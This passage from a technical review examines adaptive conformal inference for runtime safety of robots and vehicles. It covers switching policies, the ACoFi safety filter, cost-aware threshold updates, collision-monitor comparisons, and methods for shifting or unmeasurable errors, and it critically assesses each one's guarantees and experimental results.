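This derivation doesn't depend on where the scores come from. They can drift, jump or react to the controller, so the guarantee still holds under closed-loop shift, which undermined most of the earlier guarantees.

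The guarantee is modest, because a rule could ignore the data and still have a miss rate of exactly 10 percent. It would only need to set an infinite threshold on nine steps out of ten and one that always misses on the tenth. When the threshold is infinite, no aisle is wide enough for the error bound, so a robot has to stop or hand over to a fallback.

The miss rate is also an average over time, so misses can cluster. A robot that spends three of every 30 steps in a loading bay could miss on all three every time and still meet a 10 percent target exactly. Long easy stretches make clusters worse, because αₜ may climb close to 1 while the errors are shrinking. The rule then allows up to 23 misses in a row, or more than two seconds at ten steps a second, before the threshold becomes infinite.

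Finally, the robot must find out whether each bound held. A car that predicts where a pedestrian will be in half a second can check its prediction half a second later. The warehouse robot can't learn the true distance from its camera alone, so it needs another sensor to use the method.

### Slowing down when the threshold rises

Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, used a rising threshold as a signal to change controllers. They trained one driving policy to go fast and another only to avoid collisions. A separate network predicts how close the nearest vehicle will be three steps ahead, on a scale from 0 (far away) to 1 (touching). The car uses the cautious policy whenever

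prediction + threshold ≥ a fixed switching level.

A vehicle predicted to be 10 metres away scores 0.54. Suppose the switching level is 0.7. If recent predictions have been good enough to keep the threshold at 0.1, the car keeps driving fast. If worse predictions raise the threshold to 0.2, the car switches to the cautious policy at the same predicted distance. Huang and colleagues update the threshold directly instead of αₜ, raising it after a miss and lowering it slightly after a success.

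The theory assumes that the policy is "eventually safe", meaning that prediction errors become less frequent than α if the threshold stays high for long enough. The assumption is plausible when slowing down makes prediction easier, but it would fail if a slow car provoked erratic overtaking.

All training used speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, and the tests allowed up to 50. A run ended after 40 seconds or at the first collision. At the higher limit, the fast policy lasted 13.3 seconds on average and the switching policy 34.9 seconds. The switching policy averaged 25 metres per second, compared with 36 for the fast one.

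They also used reinforcement learning to train a policy that received the threshold as an input, with no fixed rule for how to react to it. It lasted only 20.1 seconds, about the same as a version without the threshold. Unlike the hand-written rule, the policy had to learn from experience how to react to a large threshold, and they say it never did because the threshold was always small during training.

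On a real four-legged robot, the same kind of rule slowed the robot down when its camera was likely to lose track of its position. This reduced the tracking error compared with a rule that used only the prediction, though the robot usually took somewhat longer. The team repeated each of three paths only three times.

### A safety filter that corrects its own switching rule

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) introduces ACoFi, a method that applies adaptive conformal inference to a *safety filter*. The filter replaces a task controller's action when the action looks too dangerous.

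The filter relies on a learned *safety value*. For each state, this value estimates the smallest safety margin the system will have from then on if it always takes the safest action. A negative value means failure can no longer be avoided. A related function, Q, estimates the same margin if the system takes a particular action first and the safest actions after that. The usual filter computes Q for the task controller's action and switches to the safest known policy when the result is below a fixed level. This method fails when Q is wrong, which is most likely in states the training data barely covered.

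ACoFi measures how wrong Q has been. One step after each action, the new camera image gives a second estimate of the same quantity. It is almost entirely the smaller of the old state's margin and the new state's safety value. The nonconformity score is the amount by which Q exceeded this second estimate, or zero if it didn't. Adaptive conformal inference turns the scores into a threshold q, and the task controller keeps control only if

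Q ≥ q + 0.98 × required safety value + 0.02 × current margin.

With a required value of 0.1 and a current margin of 2, the last two terms add up to 0.138. If Q has been accurate and q is zero, the task action needs a Q of at least 0.138, but if Q has been too high and q has risen to 0.5, it needs at least 0.638. After enough misses, q becomes infinite and the safe policy takes over regardless of Q.

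Huriot and colleagues tested the filter on a small simulated car and on an obstacle course from a standard benchmark. The table shows the average number of steps per run in which the learned safety value was below its required level. Runs lasted about 600 steps for the car and 1,000 on the course, with α = 0.2.

| Test | No filter | Fixed level | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, same dynamics as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
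| Small car, random changes in speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Small car, random changes in steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Small car, both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Obstacle course | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |

The obstacle course gives the stronger evidence. The two filters used the safe policy for about the same number of steps, 424 for ACoFi and 435 for the fixed level, so ACoFi must have switched at better moments. With the small car, ACoFi used the safe policy more often in every test, and a stricter fixed level might have done as well. On the course, both filters reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with either one.

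The guarantee is that, in the long run, the task controller's actions lead to a learned safety value below the required level on at most a fraction α of all steps. Huriot and colleagues also state this limit as a fraction of the steps on which the task controller acts, but that claim is too strong, for the same reason as with the taxiing shield. On the obstacle course, the task controller acted on about 58 percent of steps, so a 20 percent limit over all steps would allow a rate of about 35 percent on the steps where it acts.

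A larger problem is that the learned safety value may not reflect actual safety. The table counts low safety values, not collisions, and both estimates that ACoFi compares come from the same learned function. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, point out that the two estimates can agree and both be wrong. Their filter instead compares the state its learned model predicted with the state it infers from the next image. It then takes the lowest safety value within a ball around each predicted state, using adaptive conformal inference to set the ball's radius.

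In a simulated test, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. ACoFi and the other existing filters reacted too weakly, and the car hit an obstacle. The new filter's prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

Their coverage theorem is less robust than the experiment suggests. They cap the radius because a very large ball would contain states that make no physical sense, and they set the cap by split conformal prediction on earlier runs. The cap keeps the radius finite but removes the protection against arbitrary shift. The theorem therefore assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the earlier ones, which is false for a car that meets its first slippery zone.

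### Larger corrections for worse violations

The basic update lowers αₜ by the same amount whether a car brushes a lane marking or leaves the road. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, make the correction depend on the damage. They replace errₜ with

Lₜ = errₜ × (1 + βcₜ),

where cₜ is the severity of a constraint violation on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how much severity counts. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and β = 100, a harmless miss lowers αₜ by 0.009. A miss that leads to a violation of severity 0.05 lowers it by 0.059, more than six times as much.

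The controller chooses only actions whose predicted safety margin is at least the conformal threshold, so a violation can happen only on a miss. Summing the updates as before shows that the long-run average of Lₜ equals α. Since Lₜ is at least errₜ, violations occur on at most a fraction α of steps. Since Lₜ is at least βcₜ on a miss, the average severity over all steps is at most α/β, which is 0.001 in this example.

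The derivation assumes that a permitted action always exists, even when the threshold is at its maximum. Wu and colleagues suggest guaranteeing this with a backup such as emergency braking or hovering. A car already sliding off the road may have no action that meets the constraint at the next step, and then the bounds no longer hold. A violation of severity 1 can also push αₜ down to about −1, and because αₜ recovers by only 0.001 per step, the system then spends around a thousand steps at maximum caution.

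Experiments tested the method on four simulated systems whose dynamics kept changing, with tasks that rewarded the controller for leaving the safe region. The clustering problem appeared in one stretch of an oscillator simulation, where the standard method violated the constraint ten times after the dynamics changed before it recovered, while the cost-aware method violated it once.

The next table gives results for the mountain car over 10,000 steps. A lower task cost is better.

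| Method | α | Steps with a violation | Average severity | Task cost (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.00007 | −1.88 |

At the same α, the cost-aware method is much safer, but the standard method at α = 0.01 beats the cost-aware method at α = 0.1 in all three columns. Weighting by severity uses up the permitted α faster, so the cost-aware method runs at a stricter effective miss rate, and an engineer could get much of that benefit by choosing a smaller α. These figures come from a single random seed on one system, so they aren't conclusive. The cost-aware method does add a bound on average severity, which the standard method lacks.

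### Plain, robust and adaptive monitors compared

Lin and colleagues compared several ways of setting the threshold for monitors that predict collisions five steps ahead. The monitors use the robustness of a temporal-logic requirement, and the robust version adds the fixed divergence allowance described by Zhao and colleagues. The tests used two simulated cars. One was a one-tenth-scale car in a corridor, whose laser scanner lost five of its 21 beams or became noisy. The other was a racing car that had trained with one other vehicle on the track and then met up to five.

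Each cell gives recall (the share of violations that the monitor predicted), then precision (the share of alarms that were correct).

| Monitor | Corridor, five beams lost | Corridor, noisy scanner | Track, five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 0.48, 1.00 | 0.79, 0.97 | 0.82, 0.71 |
| Plain conformal | 0.56, 0.85 | 0.90, 0.79 | 0.90, 0.67 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45, 0.87 | 0.63, 0.87 | 0.77, 0.71 |
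| Adaptive conformal | 0.56, 0.92 | 0.96, 0.61 | 0.97, 0.54 |
| Adaptive, with retraining | 0.94, 0.76 | 0.98, 0.79 | 0.98, 0.59 |

The adaptive monitor's coverage stayed within its theoretical limits in every test. The plain and robust monitors fell short of 90 percent coverage under shift. The robust monitor's shortfall is unsurprising, because its allowances for shift were only 0.08 and 0.03, while the estimated shifts were larger than 0.1, the whole permitted failure rate.

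The robust monitor's lower recall is harder to explain. An allowance can only raise the threshold, so with the same calibration scores the robust monitor should raise all the alarms that the plain one does, and more. The two must have been set up differently in some other way. The experiment does show that the allowance was too small, but it is poor evidence about how a robust monitor compares with a plain one.

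With five beams lost, the adaptive monitor missed 44 percent of violations despite its valid coverage. Coverage is measured over all steps, so if fewer than 10 percent of them come shortly before a collision, a monitor with 90 percent coverage could miss all of those steps. The step size was also small (γ = 0.005), so lowering αₜ from 0.1 to zero would take more than 20 misses in a row. Over a single 200-step run, the bound allows a miss rate of about 20 percent.

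Retraining raised the average warning time in the five-beam test from 3.1 to 4.75 steps, out of a possible five. Lin and colleagues collected the stretches with the worst predictions, grouped similar ones together and trained an additional predictor for each group. The monitor then picked the predictor that best matched the current situation, so the original was still available for the parts of the course where it already worked well. Retraining improves bad predictions instead of only widening the margin around them, which is all a better threshold can do.

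### Errors that change direction or can't be measured

The adaptive methods described so far change only the size of the error bound. Wind that pushes a drone mostly eastward also changes the direction of its errors, so a round bound has to grow on every side to cover larger errors on one side. *AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) periodically refits the shape of the bound to recent errors. Each new shape changes the scale of the scores and makes the old threshold wrong, so the method recomputes the recent scores with the new shape before continuing.

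In a simulation of a drone with gradually failing motors, their method covered 92.5 percent of outcomes against a 90 percent target, with an average area of 0.04. An adaptive method with a fixed shape covered 87.4 percent with an area of 0.44. Skipping the recomputation cut coverage to 80.1 percent. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 60.1 percent. It covered 3 percent in another test, where moving agents gradually changed how they reacted to each other.

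A controller that learns a machine's dynamics during operation often can't measure its model's error directly, because the error is a difference in rates of change, such as accelerations, and many machines measure only position and speed. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) adds up the model's predicted changes over a short window and compares the total with the measured change of state. The score is the largest discrepancy over any part of the window. If the disturbance can't change faster than a known rate, a bound on this score also bounds the disturbance at every moment.

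Their controller plans ten steps ahead, so it must wait ten steps to check whether a bound held. They therefore keep ten thresholds and update them in turn. In a simulated flight between obstacles in gusting wind, the bound held 98.8 percent of the time, against a target of 90 percent, and the quadcopter got through a narrow gap. With a standard disturbance estimator, the bound held only half the time and the quadcopter crashed.

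The flight lasted five seconds at 20 steps a second, so each of the ten thresholds received about nine updates. The guarantee applies to the average over an unlimited number of updates and barely constrains the first nine, so safety on a flight this short depended on starting with a cautious threshold.
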